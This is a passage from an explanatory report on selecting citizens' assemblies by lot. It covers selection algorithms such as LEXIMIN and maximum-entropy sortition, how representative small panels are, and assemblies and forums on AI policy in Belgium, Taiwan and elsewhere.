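$$\text{A: } 0.04\times0.125=0.005\qquad\text{B: } 0.01\times0.5=0.005.$$

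Everyone who received a letter had a 0.5 percent chance of joining the panel, which is simply 50 places divided by 10,000 letters.

A keen volunteer from group A might still object that an equally keen volunteer from group B had four times the chance of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues offer a partial answer. If everyone who received a letter accepted, each would have a 0.5 percent chance. The volunteer from group A has a 12.5 percent chance because so many others declined, so the lottery leaves them no worse off than full participation would.

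### Correcting for who accepts

Flanigan and colleagues extended this reasoning to people who differ in many ways. If person $i$ accepts an invitation with probability $q_i$, their method gives that person a chance of selection proportional to $1/q_i$. For a panel of $k$ people, the chance is

$$\pi_i=k\times\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j},$$

where the sum covers everyone in the pool. In the example, $1/q_i$ is 25 for group A and 100 for group B, and the sum is $200\times25+50\times100=10{,}000$. The formula therefore gives chances of $50\times25/10{,}000=0.125$ and $50\times100/10{,}000=0.5$, the same as the quotas did. A further step turns these chances into panels of exactly 50 people and keeps each characteristic close to its expected number.

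The formula and the quotas give different results when acceptance varies within a group. Suppose half of group A has degrees and 6 percent of them accept, compared with 2 percent of the other half. Group A's 200 volunteers would then be 150 graduates and 50 non-graduates. If the only quotas are for A and B, and every volunteer within a group has the same chance of selection, graduates will take about 19 of group A's 25 places. The formula gives graduates and non-graduates 12.5 places each on average, without a quota for education.

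To use the formula, organisers need to know acceptance rates, but they only learn the characteristics of people who accept. With two groups, they can calculate the rates by comparing the pool with the population:

$$\text{group's rate}=\text{overall rate}\times\frac{\text{group's share of the pool}}{\text{group's share of the population}}.$$

The overall rate in the example is 250 out of 10,000, or 2.5 percent. Group B is 20 percent of the pool and 50 percent of the population, so its rate is $2.5\times0.20/0.50$, or 1 percent.

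When there are many characteristics, most combinations of them are too rare for this calculation. Flanigan and colleagues instead assumed that each characteristic affects acceptance separately, so their model multiplies a baseline rate by one factor for the person's age, another for their education, and so on. They fitted it to the pool for Climate Assembly UK, in which about 1,700 people volunteered after letters reached roughly 60,000. They used 1,915 respondents to the European Social Survey to represent the whole population. Older people, men, city dwellers, non-white people and people with more education were more likely to accept. The estimated acceptance rates for people in the pool were as low as 0.78 percent, compared with an average of 2.9 percent.

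With these rates, the formula gave every group an expected number of places within one place of its proportional share. In a simulated population, it also gave people nearly equal overall chances of being invited and then selected for the panel. The method organisers were using at the time gave some people less than half the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal, and others 1.3 times that chance. The simulation assumed that the estimated rates were correct, so it did not test how well the formula would work if they were wrong.

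Wrong estimates of acceptance rates can skew the selection considerably. If organisers believe that group B accepts at 2 percent when it actually accepts at 1 percent, the formula gives B about 17 of the 50 places instead of 25. People in group B then have half the chance of getting a place that people in group A have. A quota would prevent this error for group B, but not for groups without a quota. The estimates may be wrong because the background survey is unrepresentative, the samples are small, or characteristics interact in ways the model leaves out. Like demographic weighting, the method can't correct for traits that nobody has measured, such as distrust of the government.

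The method also needs enough volunteers from each group. If group B accepted at 0.2 percent, 5,000 letters would bring in only 10 people, and the formula would give each of them an impossible 250 percent chance of being selected. The organisers would have to send group B at least 12,500 letters to expect 25 volunteers. Climate Assembly UK had this problem with people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change. The pool included only four of them, fewer than their proportional number of places, so the researchers left climate concern out of their main analysis.

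### Raising the lowest chance first

Many organisers have adopted a different method, LEXIMIN, which does not require acceptance rates. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues designed it to make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow (*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, 2021). It first makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

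Suppose, for example, that a panel of two must contain one man and one woman, and one young and one older person. The volunteers are three young men, two older women, one young woman and one older man. A young man can serve only with an older woman, which gives six possible panels. The young woman can serve only with the older man, which gives one. Suppose the lottery treats the three young men alike and the two older women alike, and let $s$ be the probability that it picks one of the six panels. Each young man then has a chance of $s/3$, each older woman has a chance of $s/2$, and the young woman and the older man each have a chance of $1-s$. The lowest chance is highest when $s/3=1-s$, so $s=3/4$. The older women then each have a 37.5 percent chance, and everyone else has a 25 percent chance.

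A real pool contains far too many possible panels to list, and finding even one that meets all the quotas can be computationally hard. LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then searches for another panel that would make people's chances of selection fairer, adds it, and repeats until no panel would help. It then draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

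Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies to compare LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the method previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. LEGACY added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control anyone's chance of being on it. In the largest assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4 percent. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03 percent with LEGACY and 2.6 percent with LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance. LEGACY's was close to zero in nine of them. The exception was an assembly with loose quotas, where the lowest chance was 14.9 percent with LEGACY and 20 percent with LEXIMIN.

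The people LEGACY almost never chose had many characteristics that were too common in the pool. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but not by enough to make up for their low chance of being chosen. In the median assembly, the lowest chance of being chosen was less than a hundredth of the average. To offset that, those people would have to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2 percent or more.

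LEXIMIN mainly benefits individual volunteers rather than improving the balance of the panel. In the one assembly where the researchers checked groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the two methods represented those groups with about the same accuracy. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* reports that the German assembly on nutrition later used LEXIMIN too.

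Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN to choose their panel of 145 PRISM participants. It was the largest panel they could draw from a pool of nearly 1,400 people while keeping each proportion within a tenth of the American figure. A developer that wants a closely matched panel may therefore have to recruit about ten times as many people as it uses.

### Making every valid panel equally likely

LEXIMIN controls how often each person serves, but not who serves with whom. Its final lottery often contains relatively few panels, so two volunteers might always serve together or never. Different sets of panels can also produce the same chances for each person, and details of the software then determine which set the organisers use. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes an alternative, maximum-entropy selection, which gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability.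 The name comes from entropy, a measure of how random a draw is.

The idea is easy to explain to the public. Organisers could draw 50 names from the pool, and redraw all 50 until they meet every quota. In practice they might never finish, so the algorithm counts valid panels instead. It goes through the pool one person at a time and includes each person with a probability equal to the share of remaining valid panels that contain them. In the pool of seven, the first young man is on two of the seven valid panels, so his probability is 2/7. If he is included, the algorithm chooses one of the two older women with equal probability.

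For a real assembly, a simple version of this count could take around $10^{29}$ steps. The algorithm saves time by grouping people with the same characteristics and discarding partial panels that can no longer meet the quotas. It usually counts panels using only some of the quotas, then redraws until a panel also meets the others. It produced a panel within 20 minutes in 78 of 86 real cases. The other eight all had quotas on at least eight characteristics.

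De Azevedo and Gölz also tested how well the methods represented characteristics that had no quotas. They removed the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panels met them anyway. Maximum-entropy selection did better than LEXIMIN, which in many cases could not produce a panel that met the removed quotas. When the researchers kept each person's chance of selection under LEXIMIN but made the draw as random as possible in other respects, the results improved. So LEXIMIN did worse mainly because of its small set of panels, rather than its aim of equal chances. Maximum-entropy panels also contained a wider variety of combinations of characteristics.

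Apart from meeting the quotas, maximum-entropy selection stays as close as possible to an equal lottery among the volunteers, so it is unlikely to correct a skew that organisers have overlooked. If graduates dominate the pool and there is no quota for education, they will probably dominate the panel too. The test counted a panel as a failure whether it missed a quota by one person or by ten, so it doesn't show how far LEXIMIN's panels were from the right proportions.

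The main drawback of maximum-entropy selection is that some volunteers have a very low chance of being chosen. In the pool of seven, the young woman and the older man are each on only one of the seven valid panels, so each has a 14 percent chance, compared with 25 percent under LEXIMIN. Across 47 real cases, the lowest chance of any volunteer averaged 3.4 percent with maximum-entropy selection, 8.0 percent with LEXIMIN and 2.1 percent with LEGACY. The combined method can give volunteers the same chances as LEXIMIN, but it takes longer to run and finished in only 48 of the 86 cases.

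### Lying about characteristics

Unequal chances of selection give volunteers a reason to lie about which group they belong to. In the example of groups A and B, a volunteer from A who claims to belong to B raises their chance from 12.5 percent to 25/51, or 49 percent. If ten people do this, they will take about four of group B's 25 places on average.

LEXIMIN can make lying even more rewarding. Baharav and Flanigan explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) that it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones. Sometimes a panel can include the volunteers with the lowest chances only if it also includes someone with a rare combination of characteristics. LEXIMIN may then put that person on every panel, so anyone who guesses the right combination can secure a place by claiming it. Another method, Minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible.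 It offers the best protection against lying but can leave many volunteers with no chance of selection.

Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its basic form, it chooses the lottery that minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}}+\frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}.$$

The first fraction grows when someone's chance is too high, and the second grows when someone's chance is too low. The table shows the result of applying each method to the pool of seven, where the average chance is 28.6 percent.

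| Method | Each young man | Each older woman | The young woman and the older man, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Maximum entropy | 29% | 43% | 14% |
| Minimax | 22% on average | 33% | 33% |
| Goldilocks | 23% | 35% | 30% |

Minimax minimizes only the highest chance of selection, so it could give two of the young men a 33 percent chance each and the third none. Goldilocks avoids this. In data from real assemblies, Baharav and Flanigan found that the lowest chance under Goldilocks was usually almost as high as under LEXIMIN, and the highest almost as low as under Minimax. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that, under certain assumptions about the pool, maximum-entropy selection also limits the gains from lying as well as any method can.

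No method can do much to lower the highest chance of selection when the quotas can't be met without a particular volunteer. In the 47 cases that de Azevedo and Gölz compared, the median highest chance was 100 percent with LEXIMIN, Goldilocks, maximum-entropy selection and LEGACY alike, so in a typical assembly at least one volunteer was practically certain of a place. Someone who could guess that person's characteristics would have had a strong incentive to claim them.

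A larger pool of volunteers reduces the temptation to lie. If the organisers in the two-group example sent 100,000 letters instead of 10,000, volunteers from A would have a 1.25 percent chance of being selected and volunteers from B a 5 percent chance. Lying would then raise someone's chance by less than 4 percentage points instead of about 37. Organisers can also check some claims, such as age and address, but they can't check a person's attitude to AI in the same way.

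### Letting the public check the draw

When a computer selects a panel in private, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular volunteer had any chance of being chosen. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia describe a way to hold the final draw in public. The organisers prepare 1,000 valid panels, numbered from 000 to 999, and publish an anonymised list of each panel's members. They then draw the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. A volunteer who appears on 47 of the 1,000 panels can see that their chance is 4.7 percent. An assembly in Michigan chose its members this way in 2020.

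In 11 real cases, the researchers found lists of 1,000 equally likely panels that preserved LEXIMIN's chances almost exactly, so restricting the lottery to those lists made it little or no less fair. Maximum-entropy selection is harder to present as a list because it spreads the probability over an enormous number of panels. Organisers can draw some of those panels at random and publish them as the list, but a volunteer's chance on the list may then differ from their chance under the full lottery. For a pool of 1,000 and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee with 99 percent confidence that nobody's chance is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. For someone with a 5 percent chance, the typical difference would be about a tenth of that limit.

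A public draw proves that the last step was random, but not that the invitations went to randomly chosen people or that the volunteers described themselves truthfully. Dishonest organisers could also prepare several lists and publish the one whose panels they liked best. To rule this out, an independent observer would have to follow the process from the first invitation letter.

### Replacing people who drop out

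Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw at the last minute or fail to appear. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without stable housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Many of these people are also hard to recruit, so dropouts can undo much of what the quotas achieved.

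Organisers usually choose alternates, but they have to do so before they know who will drop out. Some select a complete second panel in the same way as the first. Suppose a panel has 25 members from each of groups A and B, and the organisers choose three alternates from each group. If one member of A and five members of B drop out, the panel will be two members of B short. The same number of alternates, with one from A and five from B, would have replaced everyone.

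Assos and colleagues propose a method that uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out. It simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. When the simulated dropouts followed the estimated risks, a set of alternates half the size of the panel worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool afterwards. The results were less clear for the actual dropouts from three American assemblies. The estimated risks helped in one assembly, but in the other two, assuming that every member was equally likely to drop out worked best, although one of these assemblies lost only one person. The researchers had little consistent data for estimating the risks, and organisers who kept better records could probably do better.

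This method picks the most useful alternates without a lottery, so it can guarantee some volunteers a route into the assembly and give others none. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, avoid this by planning for dropouts when they choose the original panel. Organisers set a lowest and a highest chance of selection for every volunteer, and the algorithm looks for a panel that will stay close to its quotas after some members leave. It also allows for errors in the estimated dropout risks and for members who drop out together, for example in bad weather. But the closer together organisers set the lowest and highest chances, the further the panel can be expected to end up from its quotas. Preparing for large errors in the estimates also tended to do more harm when the estimates were accurate than ignoring errors did when they were inaccurate.

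### Choosing between the goals

Each new quota can make the volunteers' chances less equal. Without quotas, everyone in the pool of seven would have a 28.6 percent chance of selection. If the panel only had to contain one man and one woman, each of the four men would have a 25 percent chance and each of the three women 33 percent. Adding the age quota raises the highest chance to 37.5 percent with LEXIMIN. Organisers should therefore use strict quotas only for characteristics important enough to justify less equal chances.

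Quotas should also be stricter or looser depending on what the panel will do. Loose quotas and more equal chances of selection suit a panel of raters, because a developer can weight their answers later, but an assembly that writes principles together needs stricter quotas. If an AI company pays for the assembly, a public draw is especially valuable, because outsiders may otherwise suspect the company of choosing people friendly to it. For such an assembly, a published list of 1,000 panels is probably worth a small loss of randomness.

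Sending more letters makes most of these choices easier. A larger pool contains more people from groups that rarely volunteer, reduces the reward for lying and offers a wider choice of alternates. But even with 100,000 letters, the volunteers in the two-group example would still come only from the 4 percent of group A and the 1 percent of group B who were willing to take part.

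## How closely can a small deliberating assembly match the public?

An assembly can resemble the public at the start of its work, at the end, or both. Spada and Peixoto define "input representativeness" as how well members' views match the public's before the first meeting, and "output representativeness" as how well members' conclusions match what the public would decide after going through the same process.

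Suppose that before an assembly meets, 24 of its 40 members prefer response A in the abortion example, as does 60 percent of the public. After several weekends of evidence and discussion, only 10 members still prefer A. The assembly matched the public at the start, but an opinion poll can't show whether its conclusion is representative, because the people polled haven't heard the evidence. The closest available test is to take a second group through the same process and see whether its members also change their minds.

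### Small panels and low acceptance

Spada and Peixoto examined an OECD database of assemblies and similar panels. The median panel had 40 members, three quarters had fewer than 78, and only six had more than 800. The political scientist Robert Dahl, an early proponent of such bodies, had imagined about a thousand people deliberating for perhaps a year. With 40 members, random selection alone gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on a closely divided question, and quotas usually reduce it only slightly.

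A larger panel would reduce that error but not the errors from recruitment. Official lists often omit immigrants, homeless people and people who don't vote, and most people invited from the lists decline. The median acceptance rate in the OECD data was 4 percent, and nine in ten of the panels that reported a rate had one below 11 percent.

These figures are rough. About half the panels have no recorded rate, and Spada and Peixoto discarded one entry of 367 percent and 26 entries of zero. Organisers also count acceptance at different stages. For the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, they contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so the acceptance rate is either 55 or 23 percent.

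If 4 percent of the people invited accept and 60 percent of those prefer A, support for A among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2 to 98 percent, depending on what the others think. The true figure is probably much closer to 60, but the assembly's own data can't show how close.

Some supporters of sortition blame low acceptance rates on how organisers run assemblies. One commenter on an earlier version of DemocracySpot's critique argued that acceptance could be very high if assemblies had real power, paid well and accommodated people's circumstances. Spada and Peixoto agree that incentives and influence matter but doubt that making assemblies a regular institution would be enough. Two assemblies in Ireland, which holds them often, had acceptance rates of 10 and 7.5 percent, while one in Georgia, which has almost no experience of them, had 44 percent. Even American court juries, where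 service is compulsory, tend to have too many white, older and educated members.

### Why people refuse

*Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) draws on interviews with 34 people who had declined to join one of three Belgian panels. Only about 3 percent of those invited to each panel accepted, whether the organisers phoned or wrote. The organisers covered travel and childcare but did not pay members.

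Common reasons were that people wanted to keep their free time for family or work, had other plans that day, or thought the panel would achieve nothing. Less often, people felt unqualified to discuss politics, disliked speaking in front of strangers, or rejected anything connected with politicians.

Only some of these reasons are likely to distort a panel's views. A wedding on the same weekend is unrelated to someone's views on chatbots, but distrust of politicians may well go with distrust of AI companies, and a panel without distrustful people could be too ready to accept a company's assurances. Jacquet chose interviewees for variety, so the interviews don't show what share of refusals each reason explains. People who refused both the panel and the interview may also have had other reasons.

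Payment might have attracted the business owner who preferred to spend the day working. It would probably have been less likely to attract a woman who feared other people's judgment and avoided meetings, though she often signed petitions online. Organisers could offer a short survey to people who decline to take part, which would give some evidence of how they differ from participants.

### Do members think like other people?

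A panel can match the population's demographics and still differ from it in attitudes. In Luxembourg's 2022 national climate assembly, 53 percent of members held only Luxembourgish citizenship, matching the share of nationals in the population. But 43 percent of members were very interested in politics, compared with 24 percent of the public, and 80 percent were satisfied with the government that had set up the assembly, compared with 60 percent.

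Apouey, in *Données brutes d’observation de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, raises the same concern about France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members were demographically close to the population. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) reports that members seem to have started out somewhat more favourable to climate policies than the public. Even so, a majority of the public supported all but one of the measures the members proposed. That is reassuring about the measures, but it doesn't show that another group would have chosen the same ones.

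A quota on concern about the climate could have reduced the French skew. But organisers can't also set quotas for interest in politics, confidence in speaking and every other trait that leads people to accept an invitation.

### How discussion affects the result

During discussion, a persuasive speaker or a question that nobody thinks to ask can shift the views of the whole assembly. Spada and Peixoto therefore compare an assembly to one group in an experiment that gives a treatment to whole groups rather than to individuals. An assembly shows only one outcome of the process, however many members it has.

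Suppose $k$ assemblies of $m$ members each consider the same question. Let $g$ be the typical size of the shift caused by what happens in a particular group, and $s$ the spread of individual opinion. The typical error of the assemblies' average result is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(g^2+\frac{s^2}{m}\right)}.$$

If opinion splits evenly, $s$ is 50 percentage points. If $g$ is 8 points, one assembly of 40 has a typical error of 11 points. Expanding it to 400 members reduces the error only to 8.4 points, while dividing those 400 people among ten assemblies reduces it to 3.6. Running more assemblies doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as the absence of people who distrust politicians.

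Combining results is fairly easy when every assembly votes on the same list of options, but much harder when members write their own proposals. If each of 100 ten-person groups proposed one idea, every group would have to discuss 100 ideas. An AI company could average ten panels' ratings of the same chatbot responses, but not ten constitutions the panels had written.

### What happened when organisers repeated a jury

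Spada and Peixoto know of no design that has integrated several independent panels into one process. But researchers in England have run pairs of citizens' juries, small panels that hear witnesses for several days and then vote. Both juries in each pair had the same questions, witnesses and programme. These comparisons can show how much results vary between groups, but not how people who decline a random invitation would have voted, because most or all of the jurors had responded to advertisements instead.

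In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked one pair of juries, in Manchester and Coventry, to choose between three AI systems. Each jury had 18 members. The first system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, the second gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the experts, and the third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients.

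The juries differed over screening job applicants. The Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the one with partial explanations. If both juries had been random draws from the same population and discussion had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 2 percent of the time. But this was the largest disagreement in four scenarios, so it could still be chance. It could also come from a difference between the people who applied to be jurors in the two cities.

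Two other pairs of juries considered who should be allowed to use patients' health records. Tully's *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* reports on two juries of 17 in Greater Manchester. Support for giving access to local authorities planning care homes rose from four members to ten, a majority, in one jury, but was six at both the start and the end in the other. The juries also finished with opposite majorities on access for a private company comparing death rates between hospitals, again by 10–7 and 6–11.

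Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Commercial use of health data*, asked juries of 18 in Manchester and York about eight uses of anonymised records. One use was to help family doctors identify frail elderly patients who needed extra care. Support for it fell from 16 jurors to 9 in Manchester but only from 14 to 13 in York. Manchester jurors mentioned the pride of frail people, the intrusiveness of the service and the lack of money to run it. Such objections may have influenced jurors more in Manchester than in York.

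In these two studies, the paired juries reached the same majority verdict on 12 of the 15 uses of health records. The root-mean-square gap between them was 2.4 votes, barely more than the 2.2 expected from random draws with no group effects. Two pairs are too few to rule out such effects, but these results show no sign of large ones. The juries agreed when opinion was lopsided and sometimes disagreed when it was closer, so a company should be wary of relying on one small panel to settle a close question.

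Organisers who repeat a jury should report each jury's votes separately. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* summarises three juries with the same design but gives only pooled percentages. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it hides how much the results varied between juries.

Deliberative Polls, in which people answer the same questionnaire before and after discussion, can include a control group that answers without deliberating. America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend in 2019, had one. A control group shows whether opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the news, but not whether another deliberating group would have reached the same conclusion.

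### Would an 80 percent rule help?

Several guides for organisers recommend passing a proposal only if about 80 percent of members support it. According to Elstub and Khoban's *Citizens' assemblies*, the mayor of the Polish city of Gdansk has promised to implement any recommendation with more than 80 percent support. Some defenders of assemblies argue that such a large majority makes up for an unrepresentative panel, because most of the public would still be in favour even if the result overstated public support by almost 30 points.

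The rule does protect against an unlucky draw. If the public splits evenly and nobody changes their mind, a random panel of 40 will produce at least 32 votes in favour about once in 11,000 draws. But a proposal that 70 percent of the public supports will reach 32 votes only about one time in nine. The rule therefore favours the status quo. Like the consensus formula in Anthropic's experiment, it also favours proposals that hardly anyone disputes. Spada and Peixoto expect the rule to make assemblies less radical, but acknowledge that no case studies have shown this.

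A high voting threshold also doesn't make up for arguments that nobody raised. Suppose a panel considers whether chatbots should remember users' past conversations, and everyone who would have warned that an abusive partner could read them declined the invitation. The panel might approve the feature by 38 votes to 2, even though one person who had lived with such a partner could have changed most members' minds.

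### The Irish referendums

Ireland has put several assembly recommendations to a national vote. The 2013 recommendations came from a Constitutional Convention in which a third of the members were politicians, and the later ones came from assemblies of ordinary citizens.

| Proposal | Assembly | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% in favour, 2013 | 62% in favour, 2015 |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents | Narrowly in favour, 2013 | 73% against, 2015 |
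| Allow abortion | 64% in favour of access without restriction as to reasons, 2017 | 66% in favour of removing the constitutional ban, 2018 |
| Extend the constitution's idea of the family beyond marriage | In favour, 2021 | 68% against, 2024 |
| Replace a clause on women's duties in the home with one on care | In favour, 2021 | 74% against, 2024 |

The assemblies and voters agreed on the two best-known questions and disagreed on the other three. These results don't give a success rate for assemblies, because politicians decide which recommendations go to a vote. Elstub and Khoban report that most recommendations other than those on marriage and abortion have not been taken up.

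The proposals could also change before the vote. In 2021 the assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The text put to voters in 2024 said only that the state would "strive" to support it, so some people may have rejected the wording rather than the idea. Opinions may also have changed by then, and only 44 percent of the electorate voted.

Most importantly, voters had followed a campaign and had not spent weekends hearing the assembly's witnesses. A referendum can show whether the public accepts a recommendation, but output representativeness depends on what the public would have decided after going through the same process as the assembly.

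### Informed judgment or current opinion

The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that members who change their minds during an assembly may no longer represent the public, even if they did at the start. Defenders reply that an assembly isn't meant to report current opinion. James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, says its purpose is to estimate the views people would hold if they could examine an issue properly (quoted in the Scottish Health Council's *Citizens Jury Literature Review*, 2017).

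This is a good answer to the complaint that members changed their minds, since the process is meant to inform them. But it makes the panel's composition more important. Members learn partly from one another, so a panel that lacks certain people may reach a conclusion that the informed public would not.

A more modest defence is that assemblies include a wider range of people than public meetings do. Spada and Peixoto accept that this is usually true, but point out that assemblies also spend more on recruitment. They know of only one study that compared similar processes with random and open invitations, and it found little difference in how inclusive the two were.

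An AI company that holds an assembly should therefore survey the members before they meet and ask a random sample of the public the same questions. Any difference between the two groups' answers at that point comes from recruitment or chance in the selection. If the members later change their minds, the company can't present their conclusion as what the public currently wants. It could repeat the process with another panel to find out how much the conclusion depends on who took part.

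## What have citizens' assemblies on AI and other technologies done?

Panels of ordinary citizens assessed new technologies long before chatbots existed. The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the 1980s to advise it and encourage public debate, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. In the format it developed, about 14 members of the public spent two weekends learning about a technology and deciding what to ask. They helped choose the experts, questioned them in public over several days, and wrote a report on what they agreed on. After the 1987 conference, parliament declined to fund research on genetically modified animals under its first biotechnology programme. The organisers originally recruited through newspaper advertisements and chose a mix of ages, occupations and regions from those who replied, so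 the panels were varied but not representative of the population.

Most panels on AI are larger, and many use random invitations. Few of them can point to a decision like the Danish parliament's.

### Belgium's panel on AI

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised a panel of 60 people and chose AI as the topic. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the recruitment. The organisers sent 16,200 letters, 1,170 people (7.2 percent) accepted, and the organisers filled the places by a draw with quotas. Members received 320 euros and free childcare, and only three dropped out over the three weekends.

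The organisers took the addresses for the invitations from a commercial database of three million residents. Belgium has nearly 12 million people, so most of them had no chance of being invited. Half the letters went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances. Even so, people with higher education took 47 percent of the places, against a target of 41 percent. The organisers deliberately gave more than a third of the places to people aged 16 to 24, many of whom were about to vote in European elections for the first time.

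The members agreed on nine messages, almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and people to stay involved throughout high-risk decisions such as medical diagnoses. One of the most specific messages was that the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, should treat deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI) as high risk instead of low risk. But EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met.

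Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, observed the sessions and concluded that the panel gave an appearance of public support to policies shaped by large technology companies. The panel's calls for investment and competitiveness did match existing EU policy, but its members also called the dominance of a few AI companies a danger to democracy and suggested a tax on robots. Press Club Brussels noted that some gap remained between the members' concerns and the AI Act. The panel's conclusions were therefore more independent than the term "citizenwashing" suggests. Petit and Oleart's evidence is stronger on how the organisers ran the sessions.

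### Panels in other countries

Connected by Data, a campaign group, ran the People's Panel on AI in Britain in November 2023, around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit. Its 11 members, chosen by lot, attended public events about AI and then made recommendations, but the government had no obligation to reply. Davies (2024) reports in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that many of the Belgian panel's messages echo the British panel's findings. This is weak evidence that the two groups reasoned alike, because messages this broad are likely to recur whoever takes part.

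Universities have convened panels too. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents, so the members' views can be compared with other people's. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that people use AI heavily despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

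Taiwan has the clearest example of laws that followed a panel's proposals. In 2024 its government wanted to stop deepfake fraud in online advertisements without censoring what people published. According to Tang, then the digital minister, the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. The participants deliberated in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine.

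In a transcript on archive.tw (2025), Tang says most participants wanted advertisers to verify their identity and digitally sign their advertisements, and wanted platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned ones. The deliberation was in March, and the legislature passed a digital signature law in May and an anti-fraud law in July. Tang says deepfake advertisements had practically disappeared by 2025.

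Tang was the minister responsible, and this account does not show whether the legislature would have passed the same laws without the panel. Fraud is also an easier subject than most, since hardly anyone defends it. The recruitment may have introduced bias too, because the people most wary of scams probably ignored an unexpected text message. But the panel produced a package of measures, which an opinion poll cannot do. When introducing an October 2026 interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) similarly observes that polls give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals for regulating AI.

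More assemblies may follow. A report with recommendations for the Scottish and British governments describes an assembly as key to giving the public a voice on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026). In Brussels, about 65 residents chosen by lot began meeting on 10 October 2026 for the fourth round of the region's climate assembly, which covers sustainable digital technology, including AI (Hannaert, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, 2026). The agenda includes access to digital services, since 40 percent of residents aged 16 to 74 are vulnerable to digital exclusion. The members will give their recommendations to the regional government in February 2027.

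### Meta's Community Forums

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run some of the largest deliberations on AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. A third expressed interest, and 39 percent of those YouGov then invited took part.

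Participants alternated between small video discussions, where software managed the speaking queue, and sessions with experts. They rated proposals on a scale up to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 1,108 people completed both surveys without deliberating. Chang and colleagues estimated the forum's effect by subtracting the change in the control group's average rating from the change in the participants' average. For example, Brazilian participants' support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 0.07 points, while the control group's rose by 0.42, so the estimated effect was −0.35.

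The table shows the estimated effects for three proposals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
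| People should be able to use chatbots in relationships without telling the other person | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

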